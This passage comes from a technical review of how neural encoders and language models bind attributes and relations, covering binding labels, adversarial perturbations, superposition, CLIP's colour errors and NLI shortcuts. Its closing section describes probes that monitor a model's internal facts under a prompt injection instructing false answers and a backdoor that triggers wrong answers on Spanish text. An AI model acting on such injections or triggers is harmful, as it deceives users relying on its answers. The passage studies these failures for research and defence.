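The swap reversed almost every answer, and random changes of the same size did nothing. The recovery after a double swap is especially good evidence for labels that only have to match, because it shows that the changes didn't simply damage the vectors.

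Adding labels works because the tokens stay separate. Averaging the tokens would erase the pairing, as with the coloured shapes, unless a later layer had already combined their contents.

The labels also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from texts with three people and three countries, accuracy fell to about chance (33%). Inserting labels estimated from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the same task. Mixtures of labels worked too, but the model confused labels that were close together. Larger models used the labels more reliably.

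The account has limits. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, and their main experiments used only two or three pairs in short, regular texts. A label also shows which items belong together without giving their roles. That is enough to match people with countries, but when a dog chases a cat, it leaves out which animal is doing the chasing.

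### Finding the right entity in a long list

With more pairs, the model has to distinguish more labels. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve an answer from lists of up to 20 clauses. They found three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism looks for the clause at a given place in the list, such as the second.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word in the question.
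- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

Normally all three lead to the same word, so the researchers wrote two texts that would separate them. The first pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with the question of what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with the question of what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries Ann's place in the second list, which is second, the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to pie, the answer should be "pie".

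In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer for clauses at the beginning and end. For clauses in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model, which the researchers examined most closely. Many other answers came from clauses near the right position. The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle, and which one dominated depended on what the question asked for.

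A model needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The lexical mechanism can easily answer "What does Tim love?", because the token for "tea" comes after "Tim" and can store his name. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", but that token comes too early to store anything about tea. The model first has to retrieve a pointer from the later part of the clause and then follow it back to "Tim".

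Such a pointer is hard to tell apart from the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also copied a vector that pointed to "cod" into a text that did not contain the word. The model did not answer "cod". When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, it did. At the earlier layer, the vector must therefore have held a pointer that had no match in the new text.

### How retrieval becomes unreliable

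Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of clause *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · *N*(*i* | *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex · [*i* = *i*_L] + *w*_ref · [*i* = *i*_R]

The indices *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. A term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single clause. The positional term is a bell curve *N* whose width σ depends on the place in the list. The weights *w* set each mechanism's contribution, and those for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also vary with the place in the list.

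The width of the fitted curve, σ, determines how easily the model confuses neighbouring clauses. With a σ of 0.5, the clause next to the correct one gets 14% as much positional support as the correct one. With a σ of 3, it gets 95% as much, so position alone barely distinguishes them. The curve was narrow at the beginning, widened towards the middle and narrowed again at the end.

The formula matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 obtained by treating all clauses as equally likely. The researchers made the mechanisms disagree in these runs, so the scores describe how the mechanisms combine, not how often the unaltered model answers correctly.

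Longer texts also weaken retrieval. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of irrelevant sentences between clauses, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest that this may explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. Comparing the width of the curve with the model's errors would test this.

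Such tests also need a baseline that accounts for guessing among only the answers that occur in the text. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses texts with eight pairs and 25 possible answers, and compares models with the 12.5% accuracy of guessing among the eight answers in the text rather than the 4% of guessing among all 25.

### Several entities in one token

In the binding-label account, each token's vector holds one entity and one label. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token can carry information about several entities, most reliably the current one and the one before it. The tested models made only limited use of the information about the previous entity. Newer frontier models can perform a task that depends on combining entities, so they may use this information more fully or solve the task another way.

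Information about the wrong entity can mislead a probe. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave a target and a distractor different colours and trained probes on the target's token. The probes decoded the distractor's colours almost as well as the target's, with a difference of only 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. After about 16 filler sentences, the difference was gone. The paper concludes that the model reads the pairing again from the original text when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting store. A probe on one token can therefore miss a binding that the model can still retrieve from several tokens.

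A label for each entity is also not enough when an entity takes part in several relations. If a text says that a brush was designed in France and manufactured in Australia, both countries would share the brush's label. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, like the row and column of a table. To answer where the brush was designed, a model retrieves France from the cell for that entity and relation. The direction of the relation is obvious in this example, since a country can't be designed in a brush. Applying the same analysis to sentences about one animal chasing another would show whether the indices also distinguish the chaser from the chased.

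## Does missing relational structure make encoders easier to fool with small perturbations?

An image classifier that adds up local features without checking how they fit together might mistake faint traces of many features for an object that isn't there. If so, encoders that miss relations should be easier to fool with small perturbations. This explanation is plausible, but there are several competing ones, and some of the evidence is against it.

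### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an image. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

while a person would still give the image its original label. This follows the definition in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The limit ε caps the size of the change, and *p* determines how one measures size. Many studies use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

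Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common limit lets an attack change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The effects of random changes of this size mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by about 0.17, but if every change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by 9.6. Attacks usually choose the signs using the gradient, which gives the effect of each input number on the network's error.

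This calculation is already one explanation of adversarial examples. It applies to any roughly linear score with many inputs, whether or not the network represents relations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists it in a review of explanations, alongside others based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### Would binding help?

Missing relational structure could make an encoder easier to fool if, like a BagNet, it averages the scores of separate patches. If two clear wheels each add 5 to the "bicycle" score of one patch, a perturbation that adds 0.02 to the score of each of 500 patches has the same total effect, even though no patch contains a visible wheel. A network that checked for two wheels below a frame could ignore most of this scattered evidence.

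But a unit that binds features can also be sensitive to small changes. Suppose a unit detects red squares by computing 2 × (red + square − 1.5), with negative results set to zero. Each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, so the unit outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for a red circle. The unit is harder to trigger falsely than a plain sum of red and square. An attacker has to add more than 0.5 to the inputs before the unit responds to the red circle, whereas any increase raises the sum. But a real red square is easier to hide. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 reduces the unit's output from 1 to 0.6, while the sum falls only from 2 to 1.8.

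A pairing that an encoder records only weakly may itself be easy to change with a small perturbation. In the earlier example of two nearly identical scene vectors, shifting the last number by 0.1 turns one pairing into the other, while erasing red takes a shift of 0.5. The size of the image change needed to produce either shift depends on the encoder.

### Features that predict well but break easily

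Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the label but that people cannot make sense of and a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, the network has learned real patterns in its data, and the attacker changes those patterns in the input.

In one experiment, they perturbed images towards a randomly chosen wrong class and then labelled them with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat", which looks wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on such pictures learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real cats. They also built a dataset that kept mainly the robust features. According to *Adversarial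 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), ordinary training gave nontrivial robustness only on that dataset.

This account doesn't require a failure to bind, since a fragile feature could be a fine texture in one patch or a faint relation between distant pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) brings the account closer to the bag-of-features hypothesis by suggesting that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If a network treats a nose anywhere in the picture as evidence of a dog, an attacker can add a faint one in many places. If the network required the nose to be in the right place, the attacker would have fewer options but could still add one there.

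Other researchers doubt that fragile features explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using such features.

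### When features share dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called *superposition*. Let *v*ⱼ be the direction of feature *j* and *a*ⱼ its strength. Reading feature *j* from the combined vector *h* gives

*v*ⱼ·*h* = *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ·*v*ᵢ)

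The sum is interference from the other features, like the intrusion of blue when Smolensky's role vectors overlapped. Most features are absent on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition packed more features into each dimension. The paper draws only tentative conclusions about how far this explains attacks on practical networks, because there are convincing theories that don't involve superposition.

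Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack more features together when features are rarely present, so the researchers varied the rarity across 30 networks. Vulnerability rose with packing, apart from a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. *Adversarial training*, which uses attacked inputs as well as clean ones, reduced both vulnerability and packing. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of packing, so the arrangement of features seems to matter too.

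Gorton and Lewis had no way to change how tightly a ResNet18 trained on photographs packs its features, so they could test only how robustness affects packing, not the reverse. They compared networks with different amounts of adversarial training and measured packing indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. However, reconstruction could also improve because the activations vary in fewer ways, even if the remaining features overlap just as much. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack working through interference between features, but it doesn't show that interference caused the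 errors.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the perturbation that should be most effective at pushing an input from class *j* to class *k* in a simple linear network. It changes each input feature in proportion to how much that feature's direction overlaps with the difference between the two class vectors. Gradient-based attacks matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

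### Sharing dimensions is not a failure to bind

An encoder can lose a pairing even when no features share dimensions. In this reference's first example, red, blue, square and circle each had their own coordinate, so they didn't interfere, but their sum still lost which color went with which shape.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose an encoder gives each coloured shape its own direction, but has only three coordinates for four of them:

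| Object | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, −1, 1) |

Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of −1/3, so they aren't orthogonal. But the vectors for a red square and a blue circle add up to (2, 0, 0), while those for a blue square and a red circle add up to (−2, 0, 0). This encoder therefore preserves which color goes with which shape, even though its objects share dimensions.

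Binding could even increase the crowding, since there are far more combinations than features. If an encoder of fixed size gives each combination its own direction, the superposition account predicts that it will become more vulnerable, other things being equal. A product code that reuses the same colour and shape vectors might avoid some of this added vulnerability, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

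### Units that synchronise

One type of network bears on both grouping and robustness. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, revive von der Malsburg's idea that units representing the same object should act in step. Each unit in their network, AKOrN, is a small vector of length one that rotates over several steps. Connected units pull one another towards the same direction or push one another apart. In the Kuramoto model from physics, on which they base the design, unit *i* has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

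ωᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the unit's own speed of rotation and *J*ᵢⱼ the strength of the connection. If *J*ᵢⱼ is positive and unit *j* is a quarter turn ahead, it pulls unit *i* forward. The pull vanishes once they align. In AKOrN, the units can have more than two numbers each, and the image also pulls on them.

Miyato and colleagues tested grouping by clustering the network's output features and comparing the clusters with the true outlines of objects. This measures whether the network groups local features that belong together, not whether it represents attributes or roles. On CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with textured objects, a two-layer AKOrN scored 80.5 out of 100, compared with 76.3 for a similar network without rotating units. On photographs, its clusters also matched objects better than those of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

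The researchers tested robustness on separate networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and limited perturbations to a maximum norm of 8/255. Because AKOrN starts its units in random directions, they averaged the gradient over many random starts, a method called expectation over transformation. The first five networks in the table had no adversarial training.

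| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional network with repeated steps but no rotating units | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| AKOrN, convolutional, two numbers per unit | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| AKOrN with attention, two numbers per unit | 91.2% | 51.6% |
| AKOrN with attention, four numbers per unit | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 93.7% | 73.7% |

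AKOrN is a network designed to bind, but the version that groups objects well is not the one that resists attack. With four numbers per unit, it scored 80.5 on CLEVRTex but 0.0% under attack. The version with two numbers per unit resisted attack but scored only 44.6 on CLEVRTex. Miyato and colleagues attribute that low score to poor fitting of the training data.

AKOrN normally keeps only the part of each pull that is perpendicular to a unit's current direction. In another experiment, removing this step barely changed grouping, from 80.5 to 79.0, but reduced robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%. (The 64.9% comes from a version with lower accuracy on ordinary images.) Nobody measured grouping inside the CIFAR-10 classifiers, and their training differed from that of the grouping networks, so the robust versions could still group well. But the results give little reason to think that grouping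 causes the robustness.

Resistance to noise may explain part of AKOrN's robustness. Miyato and colleagues observed that units with two numbers fluctuate noisily, and that this version behaves as if strongly regularised, or constrained from fitting fine detail. ResNets trained on noisy images reached 22% to 26% accuracy under the same attack, with about the same accuracy on ordinary images as the 64.9% version of AKOrN. This kind of noise training therefore provides some robustness, but does not account for all of AKOrN's.

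### Is the robustness real?

A network can also appear robust because the attack fails to find a perturbation that exists. If the gradient is close to zero, or changes erratically from one run to the next, it gives the attacker no useful direction. Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on them. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

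AKOrN's random starts and repeated steps make it a serious possibility that AutoAttack missed more effective perturbations. Averaging over random starts deals with some of the randomness, but the robust accuracies that Miyato and colleagues report all come from AutoAttack. They also show that perturbations eight times the usual limit produce changes that people can interpret. This suggests that the gradients carry some information, but it doesn't show that the attack found the best perturbation at the usual limit.

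A later study by other researchers, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), tested AKOrN with the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, averaging over 20 random starts at the same limit. AKOrN alone reached 64.98% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Pretraining it to predict one altered view of an image from another raised this to 76.63%, while the same pretraining left a ResNet almost entirely vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained AKOrN reached 50.44%.

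Habibi and colleagues also checked for masked gradients, using an attack that doesn't use gradients, attacks prepared on a different network, and attacks of increasing strength. These are suitable checks, and the repeated AutoAttack result makes a simple error in the original evaluation less likely. But robustness again fell sharply when they increased the numbers per unit from two to four. This could reflect either a real change in the network's behaviour or an attack that fails only on the noisily fluctuating version. An attack designed for AKOrN by researchers with no stake in the defence would help determine which explanation is right.

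### When small fields of view help

An *adversarial patch*, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change one area of an image by any amount but leaves the rest unchanged. A network that processes only small areas at a time can have an advantage against this kind of attack.

*PatchGuard* (2020) identifies two reasons ordinary convolutional networks are vulnerable to patches: their units cover large parts of the image, and they combine the units' outputs insecurely. It uses units with small fields of view, like those of BagNets, so that a patch reaches fewer of them. If a network examines every 17-pixel square in an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch away from the edges overlaps about 5% of the squares. If every unit covered the whole image, the patch could affect them all.

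A few corrupted features can still fool a model that has small receptive fields. If 95 clean features each give the right class one point, an attacker who controls five others can win by giving a wrong class 50 points through each. *PatchGuard* therefore detects and masks suspicious features before combining the rest. For some images, this makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size can change the answer. At publication, it had the best provable accuracy under patch attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

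This is a counterexample to the broad claim that ignoring how distant parts of an image are arranged makes a network easier to attack. It does not contradict the narrower hypothesis about small perturbations, because an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can alter every local feature. How a small field of view affects robustness therefore depends on what the attacker may change.

### Shape, training and corrupted images

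If networks that rely more on shape were better at resisting damage to local detail, that might support the hypothesis. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this for natural corruptions such as blur. Training on stylised images, which replace an object's usual texture, increased both shape bias and robustness. Pretraining on edge maps, which show only outlines, also increased shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. Stylised images may therefore help because they make the training data more varied, with shape bias as a side effect.

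These results don't extend directly to adversarial attacks, because corruptions, unlike attacks, aren't chosen to make a particular network fail. The ResNet-18 in Miyato and colleagues' comparison classified 81.5% of corrupted images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Shape bias is also different from binding, so the comparison between stylised images and edge maps is useful here mainly for its design, which changes the representation in two ways to test whether the supposed cause is responsible.

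### What would settle it

None of these studies isolates binding as the cause of adversarial weakness. That would take two encoders that differ in binding and as little else as possible. They could have the same architecture and get the same amount of training on the same pictures of two coloured shapes. Both would learn to name the colours and shapes. One would also learn which colour belongs to which shape, while the other would learn something of similar difficulty that doesn't involve pairing, such as the background pattern.

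Probes would have to confirm the difference, since Koishigarina and colleagues' encoders kept some of the pairing even when they learned only to report colours. The encoders being compared would also need to match in accuracy on ordinary images, sensitivity to random noise and overlap between features. Otherwise, any of these could explain a difference in robustness.

The attack should target a question that both encoders can answer, such as whether anything in the picture is red. A question about the pairing would be unfair because the encoder without binding would fail it even without an attack. Researchers would then use gradient-based and gradient-free attacks to measure the smallest perturbation that changes each encoder's answer. If the encoder that binds consistently needs larger perturbations, that would support the hypothesis. If binding is the cause, removing the pairing from that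 encoder's vectors should make it easier to fool, while removing an equally large unrelated part should not. Repeating the experiment with "above" and "below" in place of colour pairings would show whether relations between objects have the same effect.

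## Does missing relational structure make encoders easier to mislead with planted correlations?

Small perturbations work because people don't notice them. An attacker can also make a change that anyone can see, if the model has learned to associate it with a particular answer. A *correlation-based attack* adds or alters a cue that merely co-occurred with the answer in training. (This is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.) Such a correlation can arise or be exploited in several ways:

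- A natural spurious correlation is already in the data. Photographs of polar bears usually show snow, so a classifier may treat snow as evidence of a polar bear. This causes errors even without an attacker.
- An attacker can add a cue at test time to exploit something the model has already learned. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) notes that attackers can use a model's reliance on writing style in this way.
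- An attacker can plant a trigger in the training data, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The model then has a *backdoor*.

A model can sometimes resist a planted correlation without binding. If an encoder has separate coordinates for "bear" and "snow", a classifier can ignore the snow by giving it zero weight, even if the encoder is a bag of features. Binding also doesn't guarantee resistance, because a classifier can still count snow as evidence when the encoder records that the bear is standing on it. Binding matters more when the misleading feature could itself be the answer but belongs to another object.

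### A lemon beside an eggplant

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side, such as a lemon and an eggplant, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP chose the right colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. They call this error *concept association bias*. With only one object in the picture, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time.

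They attribute this to CLIP treating the image and the text as bags of concepts and favouring the text that accounts for more of the image. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow" adds little, while "purple" partly accounts for the eggplant.

A small example shows how cosine similarity can produce this error. Let lemon be (1, 0) and eggplant (0, 1), and let each one's usual colour point in the same direction as the object, with yellow at (0.5, 0) and purple at (0, 0.5). The image contains all four, and its vector is their sum, (1.5, 1.5). "Yellow lemon" is (1.5, 0) and has a similarity of 0.71 to the image, while the incorrect "purple lemon" is (1, 0.5) and has a similarity of 0.95.

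The bias disappeared with generated pictures of fruits and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. The bag-of-concepts account predicts this near-even split, because neither object's name implies either colour.

Better binding should help with the unusual colours, since even a weak record of the pairing would break the tie if the image and text vectors shared it. With natural colours, that record would also have to outweigh the association. Suppose the image and "yellow lemon" vectors each have a third coordinate of 0.3 for the correct pairing, and "purple lemon" has −0.3. The image's similarity would then be 0.71 to "yellow lemon" and 0.87 to "purple lemon", so CLIP would still choose the wrong caption. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes suggest that the image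 vector may well contain the lemon's colour, in which case the error comes from the comparison with text.

Other models showed the bias to different degrees:

| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | Right colour, one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| BLIP, contrastive output | 8.6% | 87.9% | 84.6% |
| BLIP-2, matching output | 33.0% | 62.7% | 92.5% |
| BLIP-2 with a language model | 60.4% | 37.7% | 98.4% |
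| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% | 87.9% |

OFA learned only by generating its output piece by piece, without a contrastive loss. Yamada and colleagues link the bias to contrastive training, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. OFA's score also doesn't prove that it binds colours to objects, because a model can answer correctly just by knowing that lemons are yellow.

Yamada and colleagues added a transformer layer that processes CLIP's image and text outputs together, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. With CLIP itself frozen, the layer chose the right colour 35.2% of the time when objects had their natural colours, and the other object's colour 9.4% of the time. When the colours were unusual, it was right only 21.6% of the time, and about 70% of its answers named a colour that neither object had. It had apparently learned which colours objects usually have,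 which reduced the bias towards the other object's colour without improving binding. A related model with much more image-text pretraining did better on unusual colours, choosing the right one 57.4% of the time and the other object's colour 10.5% of the time.

### A written word in the picture

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described *typographic attacks* on CLIP, in which written words change how it classifies a picture. In their best-known example, CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a note reading "iPod" to the apple.

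It is less clear that binding would prevent this error. CLIP could record that the word "iPod" is on the paper and the paper is on the apple, but it would still have to choose between the labels "apple" and "iPod". That choice depends on how much weight it gives to the word relative to the fruit. Captions often repeat words that appear in the image, so contrastive training can reward a model for matching written words with captions.

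A swap test could separate the two explanations. CLIP would choose between the captions "an apple with a label that says iPod" and "an iPod with a label that says apple". If it chose correctly but still ranked "iPod" above "apple" as a one-word answer, the problem would be the weight it gives to text, not a failure to tell which is the object and which is the label.

### Shared words and reversed roles

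In language, the clearest example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis. If every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, the answer is usually yes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples of this overlap in the MNLI training data where the answer is yes and 261 where it is no. A model that always answers yes in these cases is therefore right 89% of the time, and the examples it gets wrong make up less than one in a thousand of the full training set.

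HANS tests whether a model assumes that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "the doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. HANS also tests two narrower rules, that a premise implies any unbroken string of its words and that it implies any complete clause within it. HANS has 10,000 examples for each rule. The rule gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. HANS takes its core vocabulary from Ettinger and colleagues' role test, so that plausibility doesn't reveal the answer.

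Four models trained on MNLI (a bag-of-words model, a recurrent model, the tree-based SPINN, and BERT) almost always answered "entailment" on HANS, so they did well when that was correct and mostly scored below 10% when it wasn't. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge". Human experts scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Online workers scored 76%, with similar accuracy for both answers, so they don't seem to have relied on the same shortcuts as the models.

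McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT's failure came more from its training examples than from an inability to represent structure. The same pretrained model does well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models generally did very well, except for the bag-of-words model, which still failed where the answer depended on word order.

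Retraining shows that BERT's design lets it use the relevant structure, which a bag of words cannot do. It doesn't prove that BERT's original vectors contained the roles, because retraining adjusts the whole model. The models didn't always learn the general rule. When the added data included only passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that did.

A model may not use relational structure even when its input includes it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained models on graphs that mark who does what to whom, without the original text. These models favoured "entailment" on HANS even more than models trained on text. The paper suggests that they learned to check which elements the two graphs share and ignore how those elements are connected.

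More recent training methods reduce the problem in BERT but don't remove it. *UNMASK* (2026) finds shortcuts in the training data and trains the model to avoid them. This raised accuracy on the word-overlap cases where the answer is "no" from 9.5% to 54.3%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing between the two answers. Results varied widely between runs.

The evidence for newer language models is less direct. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI examples and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Without nouns, a sentence rarely shows who did what to whom, so the models must get many answers from other cues or from memory of the benchmark. These scores don't show whether the models would still make BERT's mistake,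 because the test deleted nouns rather than reversing roles.

### Representing objects separately

*Object-centric* models are designed to represent each object with its own vector, called a slot. If this separation works, a misleading change to one object should not change the other objects' vectors.

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested four object-centric designs on five sets of artificial scenes. They changed one object's colour, shape or texture to something absent from training, such as the texture of a Japanese print. A small model trained to read object properties from the designs' vectors still worked about as well on the unchanged objects. Changes to the whole scene, such as cropping it or covering part of it, sometimes caused severe errors, depending on the model and the change.

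The experiment supports the idea that separate vectors keep local damage from spreading, but it doesn't test resistance to misleading correlations, because object properties in these scenes were independent of each other and of other objects. An object-centric model trained on scenes where red objects are nearly always square could still learn to predict a square whenever an object is red.

Object-centric models also don't reliably withstand ordinary image damage. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) measured how well six of them outlined objects in damaged pictures. SPAIR did best on clean pictures, scoring 73.0 on a standard overlap measure. Random noise lowered its score only to 71.1, but clouds lowered it to 49.0 and changes in brightness to 30.9. Training on damaged pictures did not guarantee better results.

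### Removing the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested misleading backgrounds directly. Their method uses a segmentation model to outline everything in a picture. It then cuts out each object, places it on a grey background, enlarges it and gives it to CLIP separately. It selects one cut-out as the main object and classifies the picture from that alone.

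Selecting the main object was difficult. The researchers compared two methods. One selects the cut-out for which a group of CLIP models makes the most confident predictions. The other selects the cut-out with the highest probability for the correct label, which is impossible in practice because it requires the correct label in advance. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on four datasets with misleading backgrounds or nearby objects. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this is the accuracy on the group of pictures where CLIP does worst.

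| Dataset | Whole picture | Selected by certainty | Selected using the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The last column shows what CLIP could achieve with nearly ideal selection. Its numbers may be slightly too high because the method uses the correct label to help choose among several cut-outs. Without the label, the method still helped on three datasets but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9.

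Some of the improvement may come from enlarging the object. The researchers also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole picture together with an outline of the object to focus on. On Waterbirds, using the correct label to select the outline raised AlphaCLIP's accuracy from 79.8% to 89.1%, a smaller gain than with cut-outs. Rubinstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the remaining influence of the background, but the object also isn't enlarged in AlphaCLIP's input. Enlarging the object while keeping some of its background would help separate these effects.

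Some errors on pictures with unusual backgrounds have causes other than the background. The CounterAnimals dataset compares animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, with the same kinds of animals in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower in the less common settings. With the backgrounds removed, the gap was still 8.5 points, so the pictures from less common settings seem to be harder for other reasons too.

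Cutting an object out of an image removes misleading cues around it, but does not make the encoder better at representing relations. A paper label stuck to an apple would remain if the outline included the label. Cutting out the object could also remove useful information, since someone holding a violin bow is easier to recognise as a musician when the violin is in view.

### Reading the facts behind a wrong answer

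A misled model may still represent its input correctly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested this on Tulu-2-13b, a language model based on Llama 2. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method reads these facts from the model's token vectors in three steps:

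1. Linear probes find the tokens that represent names, countries, occupations and foods.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method measures how well its binding label matches the label of each name.
3. It assigns the item to the name with the best match.

To find the part of the vectors that holds these labels, the researchers moved the labels of two people and two countries to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then shifted a person's vector by *x* and a country's by *y*, with opposite shifts for the other pair, and measured the average probability of the correct answers, *F*(*x*, *y*). Without any shift, this is 0.5. It rises only when *x* and *y* are directions that the model matches with each other. The matrix of second derivatives

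*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*)

therefore shows which directions carry the binding. Its 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap which country went with which person.

The researchers then made the model give wrong answers in two tests. In one, they added an instruction to answer falsely (a *prompt injection*). In the other, they fine-tuned the model to answer incorrectly whenever the text was in Spanish (a *backdoor*). Prompt injection is only loosely a correlation-based attack, since the model is following an instruction, but both tests can show whether a wrong answer reflects a lost binding.

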